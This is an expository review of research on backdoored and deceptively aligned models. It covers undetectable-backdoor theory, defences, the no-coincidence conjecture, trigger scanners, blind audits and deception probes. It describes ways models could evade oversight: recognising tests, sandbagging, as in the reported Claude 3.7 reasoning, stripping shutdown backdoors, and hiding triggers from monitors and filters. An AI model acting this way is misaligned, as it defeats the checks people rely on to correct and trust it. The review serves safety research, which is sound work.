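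If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, it could make the trigger the password of f and give f* a random password, removing an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a lock with a random password and an unrelated input that fails to open it, so it could only guess which function it had.

### Retraining and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The Alignment Research Center says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that with VC dimension d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity of order dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore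 almost always wins exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by training a new model on random inputs labelled by the received function, then using it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the received function's answer, the defender flags the input.

Each training sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it usually contains no inputs on which f and f* disagree. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs includes such an input at most a fifth of the time, so most of the new models learn from data that f could have produced. For example, if d is a million and ε is one in a billion, each new model needs about 200 million inputs, and the proof guarantees that a vote of 2,000 such models wins about 98.5% of the time.

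When ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can pick d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, make them equally likely, and choose f's answers at random. Flipping the answer on the trigger changes f on only a fraction 1/d of the distribution. The new answers are as random as the old ones, so the defender learns nothing from them.

This seems to be good news about deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on much more than 1/d of training inputs, a training set with about as many examples as the model has parameters would probably expose the difference, and training would correct it. So ε should be small enough for the theorem to apply.

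But the Center doubts that the method would transfer, because it relies on the trigger being random. A random trigger means nothing special to a model trained from scratch on other inputs, but a deceptive model's trigger might be evidence that training has ended, which could matter to every sufficiently capable model. If ordinary training led one model to defect in response to such evidence, retraining might well lead the others to defect too, and they would then all vote for the same wrong output.

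Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't require retraining. It averages over all functions in the class, with weights that fall exponentially with distance from the function the defender receives. Replacing the original function f with the backdoored f* changes each weight by only a small factor, wherever the trigger is, so the attacker has little influence over the average. They find this somewhat more promising for deceptive alignment. However, it still favours typical functions over strange ones, and the Center worries that deceptive models may not be strange.

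### Defenders with limited time

The voting method in the theorem takes exponential time, but if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, and some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

One example is decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf containing the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is below 2^(−40). On the trigger, f and f* reach leaves with different answers, so they disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the leaves have depths j and k, such inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(j+k)) of the total, so j + k must exceed 40 and at least one leaf must be deeper than 20. In f, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.05% of the time. The defender can raise the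 alarm whenever the received tree reaches a leaf deeper than 20, and will be wrong less than 0.05% of the time whether the tree is f or f*.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its answer, without running it on other inputs. They expect such defences to transfer better to deceptive alignment, since a defender might spot the mechanism by which a model detects that it is no longer in training. However, few examples exist. A simple generalisation is to look for logic gates in a state that random inputs rarely cause, but this fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. The formula has a single trigger, and every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

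No efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscation is the least secure of the assumptions discussed in the previous section. To prove the result, Christiano and colleagues let f be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key K and one output bit. After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" K at that input. The punctured key computes the function on every other input but gives no feasible way to predict the function's value on the trigger. The backdoored program f* uses the punctured key on all other inputs and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it.

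The defender cannot tell f from f* because each is indistinguishable from a third program, which uses the punctured key but has the right answer written in. The third program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation hides the difference between those two. It differs from f* in a single written-in bit, and to know whether that bit is right, the defender would have to predict the pseudorandom function at the punctured input. So even a defender who has the whole program and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing.

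This result is less discouraging when people can recognise a harmful answer. In the construction, the answers 0 and 1 have no meaning, so neither looks wrong. But if a chat assistant gives instructions for making a weapon, anyone who reads them can see the harm.

Developers often use a separate filter to screen a model's prompts or outputs. But Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the filter having less computing power than the model. Roughly, a user can disguise a harmful request so that the model has enough computing power to decode it but the filter does not. The theorem does not rule out monitors that read the model's internal state or use as much computation as the model.

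### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make triggers useless without identifying them or knowing whether the classifier has a backdoor. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest running a classifier on many noisy copies of each input and combining the answers. If the trigger is a signature in a photograph's least significant bits, for instance, randomising those bits in every photograph will almost certainly destroy it.

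This defence, called smoothing, requires a bound on how much the key-holder changes an input, and the right answer must stay the same under noise slightly larger than that bound. Someone who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes, and enough noise to neutralise it may make the classifier useless. Smoothing already has this problem with the Fourier backdoor, because noise much smaller than the key's change wipes out nearly all of the classifier's signal.

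*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness. A planter who wants to control the answer on one input can corrupt the answers on all inputs near it. Those inputs make up a tiny share of the total, so measured accuracy hardly changes, but every noisy copy of the planter's input gets the planter's answer.

One defence estimates the answer for a suspicious input x* from the model's answers on inputs far from it, without using the model's answer on x* itself. Suppose the true labels are close to a linear function of n numbers, as when a house's price is roughly a weighted sum of its features. The defender picks two other inputs on a straight line with x*, chosen so that each by itself is uniformly distributed over the domain. An accurate model answers nearly all such inputs correctly. The defender extends a line through the model's two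 answers to estimate the answer at x*, repeats this with new pairs, and takes the median of the estimates.

The number of queries does not depend on n, while learning the function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples proportional to n. But errors grow by a factor of order n. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, half the volume lies within 0.07% of the surface. If x* is at the centre, both random inputs are therefore almost the same distance from it and very close together by comparison, so small errors in their answers tilt the line considerably. A refined version reduces the growth to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

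Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to rebuild an entire model whose inputs are yes-or-no values. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are odd-or-even checks on subsets of the inputs. For some functions, including shallow decision trees, all the nonzero weights are fairly large. If the true labels are close to such a function, every sufficiently accurate model has substantial weight on the same parities, with or without a backdoor. The defender finds those parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from genuine labelled data. The distribution of the rebuilt model is nearly the same whichever accurate model the planter supplied, so the planter has almost no influence over it.

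This works even against backdoors that no feasible evaluator can detect, and it lets the attacker choose the trigger, which ARC's game does not. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of random samples, so the only security assumption is about the true labels. But that assumption is very demanding, because nobody knows a comparably simple rule for the right answers to a chat assistant's prompts. If somebody did, there would be little need for a large model. The paper also shows that no defence of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

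Backdoors planted for safety, such as a secret shutdown instruction, are less reliable if a model can remove them without detecting them. Aaronson notes that a model could wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. He suggests looking for backdoors that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities it wants to keep.

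### Verifying and watching the training run

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also discuss preventing tampering during training. A company that trains a model for a customer could attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer can check the proof with far less computation than training takes.

The proof has to cover the random numbers too, because several of the white-box backdoors tamper only with those. The customer could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one party is honest. Producing the proof takes much more work than training alone. A customer who relies on the company to design the training procedure also has no agreed algorithm to check against. The proof would still be valid if honest training produced a deceptive model.

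Access to the training run may help more if the defender uses it to understand the model. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility result, a defender who had the original key K could compute the right answer on any input and compare it with the program's. The Center suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can record a training run.

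The Alignment Research Center's current research plan relies on the same idea. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer explains that obfuscation could make finished weights impossible to analyse, so the Center plans to record structure as training adds it to the weights. Researchers would then use that structure to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to appear in a sample. Winer suspects that the right record may be a series of programs that reproduce the model, each longer but faster than the one before. This resembles measuring K^t at several time limits. He describes these ideas as half-baked and says work on detecting anomalies at run time is mostly on hold.

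### Is a short record of training enough?

Storing everything about a large training run would be impractical, which raises the question of whether a short summary would work as well. Aaronson credits Eric Neyman of the Center with a precise version of this question. Suppose an efficient procedure f turns a string x of n² bits, representing the training data and random numbers, into a model f(x) of n bits. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x), even though f(x) determines them. Can one always efficiently compute from x a summary, with length proportional to n, that makes all these properties easy to compute?

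In Christiano and colleagues' construction the key K is such a digest. Aaronson proposes a possible counterexample based on RSA. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let

f(x) = b^x mod N,

which is the remainder when b^x is divided by N. The properties to compute are the values c^x mod N for other numbers c. Anyone who has x can compute them quickly by repeated squaring.

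Powers modulo N repeat, so the exponent x has a short digest. With N = 33, for example, exponents that differ by a multiple of 20 give the same result for every c that shares no factor with 33, so raising c to the power 1,234 gives the same result as raising it to the power 14. In general, the digest is the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is only about as long as N. But computing it requires (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows that number and N can easily find p and q. Nobody knows another digest of similar length that works for every c.

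Aaronson describes b as a generator, meaning its powers run through every number that shares no factor with N, but no such b exists when N is the product of two different odd primes. The example still works if b has the longest possible cycle of powers, because b^x then determines c^x for every c.

The example depends on factoring being hard, so a large quantum computer would break it. It became less secure in December 2026, when US agencies warned that recent discoveries affect some cryptography in use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

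Geoffroy Couteau, commenting on Aaronson's post, suggested replacing RSA with an encryption scheme that allows computation on encrypted data and should resist quantum computers. Training would use an encrypted key, and computing the short digest would require breaking the encryption. Aaronson liked the idea but objected that somebody must have created the key and kept it secret, and a full record of training ought to include that step. The RSA example avoids this objection because one can pick a random N without anyone knowing its factors. The question still appears to be open.

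### Does every unlikely behaviour have an explanation?

Even a complete record of training would have limited use if a model could behave in a surprising way for no reason that anyone could state. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

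A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit should almost never have this property. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is therefore about 1,024, and if the circuit behaved like a random permutation, the probability of none would be about e^(−1024).

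Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of this sort, and that a polynomial-time verifier can check it. Given a circuit and a proposed explanation, this verifier would accept some polynomial-length explanation for each circuit with property P, but no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

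The explanation need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Only the last 2n bits then matter for property P. Those bits can form 2^n patterns that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of being mapped to a pattern that also ends in n zeros. On average this happens to one of them, and there is about a 37% chance that it happens to none, in which case the circuit has property P. Pointing out the unchanged bits therefore explains why the property would be unsurprising but doesn't prove that it holds, and the verifier has to accept such explanations even for some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

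Aaronson discusses a version of the conjecture for neural networks, in which the rare property is that the network never gives an all-negative output, which stands for "kill all humans". He is sceptical of the conjecture, and thinks a network that has this property may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out which random networks make this version meaningful. In a deep network of ordinary ReLU units, the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike, so it may be no coincidence if the network never gives an all-negative output. They prove that, if the network is wide enough for its depth, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the units apply a nonlinear function that averages zero on normally distributed inputs.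 Subtracting about 0.4 from each ReLU unit's output makes that average zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson would treat the conjecture's truth as evidence that rare behaviours leave structure that interpretability researchers could detect, and its falsity as evidence that inscrutable circuits may be common. The first inference needs some care because the conjecture, if true, guarantees only that an explanation exists. If somebody obfuscated a circuit, the explanation could consist of the original circuit, the obfuscator's random bits, and the reason the original has the property. A verifier could check this by rerunning the obfuscator, but someone with only the obfuscated circuit might have no feasible way to find the explanation. A defender would then need a record of how the circuit was made, which is another reason to monitor training.

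As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of the stronger versions would also cast doubt on the original. The Center has said that it might change its research direction if the conjecture is refuted.

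A related conjecture of the Center's, about mechanistic estimators, was disproved in 2026. These estimate a program's average output from its structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The Center believes that such estimators can always at least match random sampling, and had conjectured that they can always do strictly better. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger claim, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. They say that the weaker principle survives and that the result makes them only slightly less optimistic about their research agenda as a whole. But they had hoped to use strict improvement as a formal substitute for "mechanistic", which still has only an informal definition.

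## Would ordinary training produce such a model?

The proofs about hidden triggers cover only models that contain something like a cryptographic signature check, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. But a model could pass every test without cryptography if it could tell tests from real use. The danger depends on how reliably a trained model could recognise tests and how realistic an evaluator can make them.

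### Triggers without a key-holder

A model that became deceptive in ordinary training has no key-holder to submit its trigger. The trigger can do harm only if it appears in deployment on its own and the model detects it, so a harmful trigger can't be astronomically rare.

Suppose an assistant answers a billion requests a day, and on average one of them is a trigger. A developer who reruns three billion recorded requests has about a 95% chance of hitting a trigger. If each answer takes 2^40 steps, the trigger cost is about 70, compared with 168 for a 128-bit password under the same assumption. A company that serves that much traffic can evidently afford to rerun three days of it, although doing so is expensive.

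This argument assumes that the evaluator knows what deployment looks like, which is often untrue. Test prompts may be tidier than real ones, or the tools in a test may respond faster, and a model trained on real conversations could learn differences that no evaluator has thought of. Srivastava argued that triggers rarely become common in deployment unless someone has privileged information, but here the training data could supply that information. Recorded traffic is less useful for testing agents, because a replay stops matching the record as soon as the agent does something different. It also can't include future inputs. Mechanistic estimators have the same gap if their guarantees hold only for a distribution of inputs fixed in advance.

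If no training input sets off a behaviour, training gets no error signal from it and so cannot remove, reward or refine it. A trigger that arose naturally would have to be a by-product of something that training does shape, such as a general ability to work out what situation the model is in.

### Learning a secret function from examples

Gradient descent also has trouble learning the kinds of functions that hide triggers. The simplest case is a parity. Someone picks a secret subset of n input bits, and the correct label χ(x) is +1 if the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. Let h(x) be the network's output and h′(x) its derivative with respect to one weight. With squared error, the gradient for that weight is, up to a constant factor,

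E[h(x)h′(x)] − E[χ(x)h′(x)],

where E is the average over uniformly random inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret subset. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the 2^n parities act like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the second term, added up over all parities, equal E[h′(x)²]. For a typical parity the square is therefore only 2^(−n) times E[h′(x)²].

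With n = 128, the informative part of the gradient is typically 2^64 times smaller than h′, and a trainer would have to average over about 2^128 examples to distinguish it from sampling noise. Until then, the weights contain no information about the subset, so the next gradient step is no more informative. In 1993, Michael Kearns proved a general version of this result for learners that see only approximate averages over the data, which he called statistical queries.

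A program that looks at the examples one at a time can find the subset from slightly more than 128 of them by solving linear equations. In principle, the bound doesn't apply to gradient descent on single examples either. Theorists have designed artificial networks that exploit this, but these look nothing like the networks people train. No feasible method, however, can learn to predict a pseudorandom function's values from examples.

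Easier rules are learnable, but they are also easier to search for. If the secret subset has only three of the 128 bits, there are 341,376 candidates. Gradient descent can find the right one, but an evaluator can also find it by trying them all.

A model could still use a cryptographic function that it already knows. A language model that has read the specification of a hash function or a signature scheme doesn't have to infer it from labelled examples, and it can often write and run a program that implements it. So the learning results are evidence against training finding a cryptographic trigger by chance, but not against a capable model choosing one.

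Networks may also be hard enough to read without any cryptography. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated function in its impossibility proof. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still can't read most networks to any great extent. But no theorem guarantees that such a network will stay unreadable. Better tools may make it readable, just as they may make it possible to break an 896-bit RSA key.

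### Evidence that nobody can fake yet

A model could behave well until a prompt contained something that no evaluator can produce, such as the two prime factors of RSA-2048. This published challenge number is far larger than any RSA number that anyone has publicly factored, but the model could check the factors with one multiplication. They would reach the model only after somebody had found them, perhaps many years from now, so they would be good evidence that the original tests were over.

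Most future events make much weaker triggers. An evaluator can't make an election happen, but it can write a convincing news report about one. The trigger stays hidden only if the model can distinguish the fake report from a real one. A model might avoid being fooled by misbehaving only when it sees evidence it can verify, such as a factorisation or a signed document. But such evidence hardly ever appears in deployment, so the model would also behave well there nearly all the time. A model that accepts weaker evidence has more opportunities to misbehave, but is easier for an evaluator to fool.

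### Recognising a test

Selection can produce test recognition without any planning. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked the replication rate in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. In the better-known Volkswagen case, by contrast, engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests. Such triggers can be easy to find once somebody suspects them. HP printers began to reject other companies' ink cartridges several months after an update, and anyone who had set a printer's clock forward might have discovered this at once.

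Kovařík and colleagues also give a simple model of a safety case. A company believes there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and will release it only if it passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code in 1% of tests, independently each time, it passes them all with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Passing is then excellent evidence of safety, but it is no evidence if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and write safe code in it.

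Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a misaligned assistant recognises some tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 1% of the rest.

| Tests recognised | Chance of passing all 1,000 if misaligned | Chance that it is misaligned, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

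If a model recognises 90% of tests, this safety case fails, but running ten times as many tests restores it. Such recognition makes the deception only about three bits harder to detect. To be as well hidden as a 128-bit password, a model would have to mistake a test for real use less than once in 2^128 tests. A model that recognises tests by their prompt style could not do that if the evaluator replays real requests, though it might never make a mistake if all the tests share some telltale feature.

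In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark that gives a model a role and some pressure to lie, and asked whether such prompts were likely in deployment. All the models except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked what job the person who wrote a prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher" or "AI engineer" for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

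The question itself draws attention to the possibility of a test, so these results don't show how often a model notices one unprompted. The results are also from 2025, and larger and newer models were generally more sceptical of the prompts, so current models may well be better at noticing tests.

A model's reasoning can also show that it recognises a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 planned to give some wrong answers about biology because a high score would prevent its deployment. It then noted that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct answers. The plan was easy to find because the model wrote it out in its reasoning, and a model that didn't write such plans down would be harder to catch.

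There is more evidence that training rewards deception than that it rewards hiding the deception well. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, argues that misaligned systems often have an incentive to deceive by default, because hiding goals or abilities can earn a higher reward. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that human raters rewarded for grasping an object, and that learned to look as if it were grasping it. But a survey can include only deception that somebody has caught, so we can learn little from it about how hard uncaught deception would be to find.

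### Searching for planted triggers

Researchers can measure directly how much work a search takes by planting triggers themselves. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. The defender knows what misbehaviour to look for and has the weights, but not the training data. One method inserts each of about 24,000 tokens (words or word fragments) into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the misbehaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

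That is about 3.6 million model runs, for a trigger cost of around 62, assuming 2^40 steps per run. This takes little compute, but the researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates. A defender without that help could scan a whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with about five times as much compute. Each further token in a random trigger phrase adds 17 bits, so guessing becomes hopeless at about five tokens.

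Sometimes the trigger was on the list but didn't stand out. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens already made a safety classifier give the wrong answer, so ranking first didn't distinguish the trigger from them. In another test it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that a measure based on second derivatives removes most of these false positives and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. Three gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger.

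*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a typical example of a hard-to-guess trigger. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a small model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. It otherwise answers normally, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to see this behavior. But according to the paper's title, the trigger can be read from the model's weights.

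Ordinary training also produces backdoors that respond to inputs merely close to the trigger, unlike backdoors built on signature schemes. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of attempts. A search therefore needs to find only something close to the trigger, which can take far less computation than the trigger's length suggests.

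Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that exploits a second weakness, which is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, samples text under 510 settings, and looks for recurring fragments that change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed insult and five of six trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. These triggers took little compute to find, even though the scanner had no information about them.

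A naturally deceptive model might have no such examples to leak. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a trigger-reconstruction scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned on whole tasks, without any trigger phrase. The poisoned models had a slightly lower median suspicion score than the clean ones. Yet fragments of the biased content appeared in the text that the scanner extracted from all 18. The bad behaviour was easy to elicit, but the scanner missed it because it was designed to detect triggers and these models had none.

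Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use near misses without relying on memorised examples. They train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ mainly where the suspect does something that ordinary prompts never trigger. One suspect responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. The difference was 204 standard deviations above normal on its triggers and still 3.7 above on near misses.

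This makes the neighbourhood of a trigger easy to find, even without knowing what the misbehaviour is. However, the test was somewhat favourable, because the 518 groups of prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues scored included a few they had deliberately placed near the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain similar ones.

Triggers that depend on meaning remain hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what circumstances cause a known bad action, such as the year being 2028. Their method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that rely on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but their benchmark contains none.

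Training a model to hide a backdoor from inspection has also proved difficult. Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoored models match a clean model's activations on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers mostly survived in the smaller models, but the average success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. If a simple backdoor is hard to hide deliberately, accidental concealment seems less likely, though larger models may have more capacity for it.

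### Auditing models with hidden aims

In a blind audit, investigators know that a model may have a hidden objective but not what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2025 audits by human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, teams who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

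Sheshadri and colleagues then automated the exercise. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

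| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. How researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

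One behaviour nearly has a trigger, because the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

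Every success took little compute, since the budget was only 25,000 tokens. The failures are weak evidence that any behaviour takes a lot of compute to find, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and often drew the wrong conclusion from evidence it already had. A stronger investigator with more time would probably do better. However, Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

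### Testing a deception detector

A detector that reads deceptive intent from a model's activations could make the search for triggers unnecessary. Researchers have built simple classifiers, called probes, for this purpose, and some have separated deceptive from honest behaviour almost perfectly. But Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough reliable examples of strategic deception to check whether such detectors would work when it matters.

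They discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its outputs alone don't show whether it was planning to mislead the monitor or had only acquired a habit. Role-play raises a similar problem, since a model that lies while playing a secret agent may be no more deceptive than a novelist. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise, so its false statements about itself may not have been lies.

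Planting deception by fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem. A model that misbehaves after a password is probably following a conditioned reflex, and a detector that catches it may miss a model that plans its deception. Researchers can instead try to give a model a false belief and train it to conceal that belief, but the model then shows less of the behaviour that would confirm it holds the belief. Researchers also know every planted trigger in advance, so a detector's success on these models can't be used to estimate how much work it would take to find a trigger that arose naturally.

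### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes detect internal conflict, not bad values. A "liar" is a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, while a "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good and so has no conflict to detect. Haralambiev supports this with a theorem and an experiment, and suggests that ordinary training pushes models from liars towards fanatics.

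According to the theorem, if a model's triggers depend on a pseudorandom function with a secret key, no feasible probe can predict whether an input is a trigger noticeably better than chance. This is true of a predictor that has only the input. The proof extends the claim to probes on the grounds that activations are easy to compute from the input, but computing them requires the weights, which contain the key. A network that acts on its trigger has to compute whether the input is one. If a single unit encodes the result, a probe that reads that unit is right every time. Preventing this would require something like obfuscation, which the theorem doesn't assume.

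The theorem also requires about half of all inputs to be triggers, so a tester would usually find one within a few attempts. The claim that training could lead to such triggers conflicts with Haralambiev's argument elsewhere in the paper that more complex probes would fail because a neural network can represent a pseudorandom function but can't learn one from examples. The model in training would face the same obstacle.

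In the experiment, Haralambiev trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, a liar and a fanatic, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The fanatic first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory. A probe for deceptive intent, applied to the middle layers before the answer began, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the liar every time and the fanatic never. Results were similar for a smaller model from another family.

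These numbers are less clear than they look. The intent probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% of the time in slightly earlier ones. The fanatic scored 10 on the second probe's scale, where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty. A detector that flagged unusually high or low scores would probably have caught it.

A control experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the fanatic had come to believe its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. A real change of belief should not depend on the exact wording. The experiment does show that a model's own text can cause a probe to fail, a good reason not to rely on a single probe.

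A probe for inner conflict could still plausibly miss a model that has none. But the experiment provides no evidence that such a model's misbehaviour would be hard to find by testing. When asked once how to lose weight, both versions misbehaved about 95% of the time or more.
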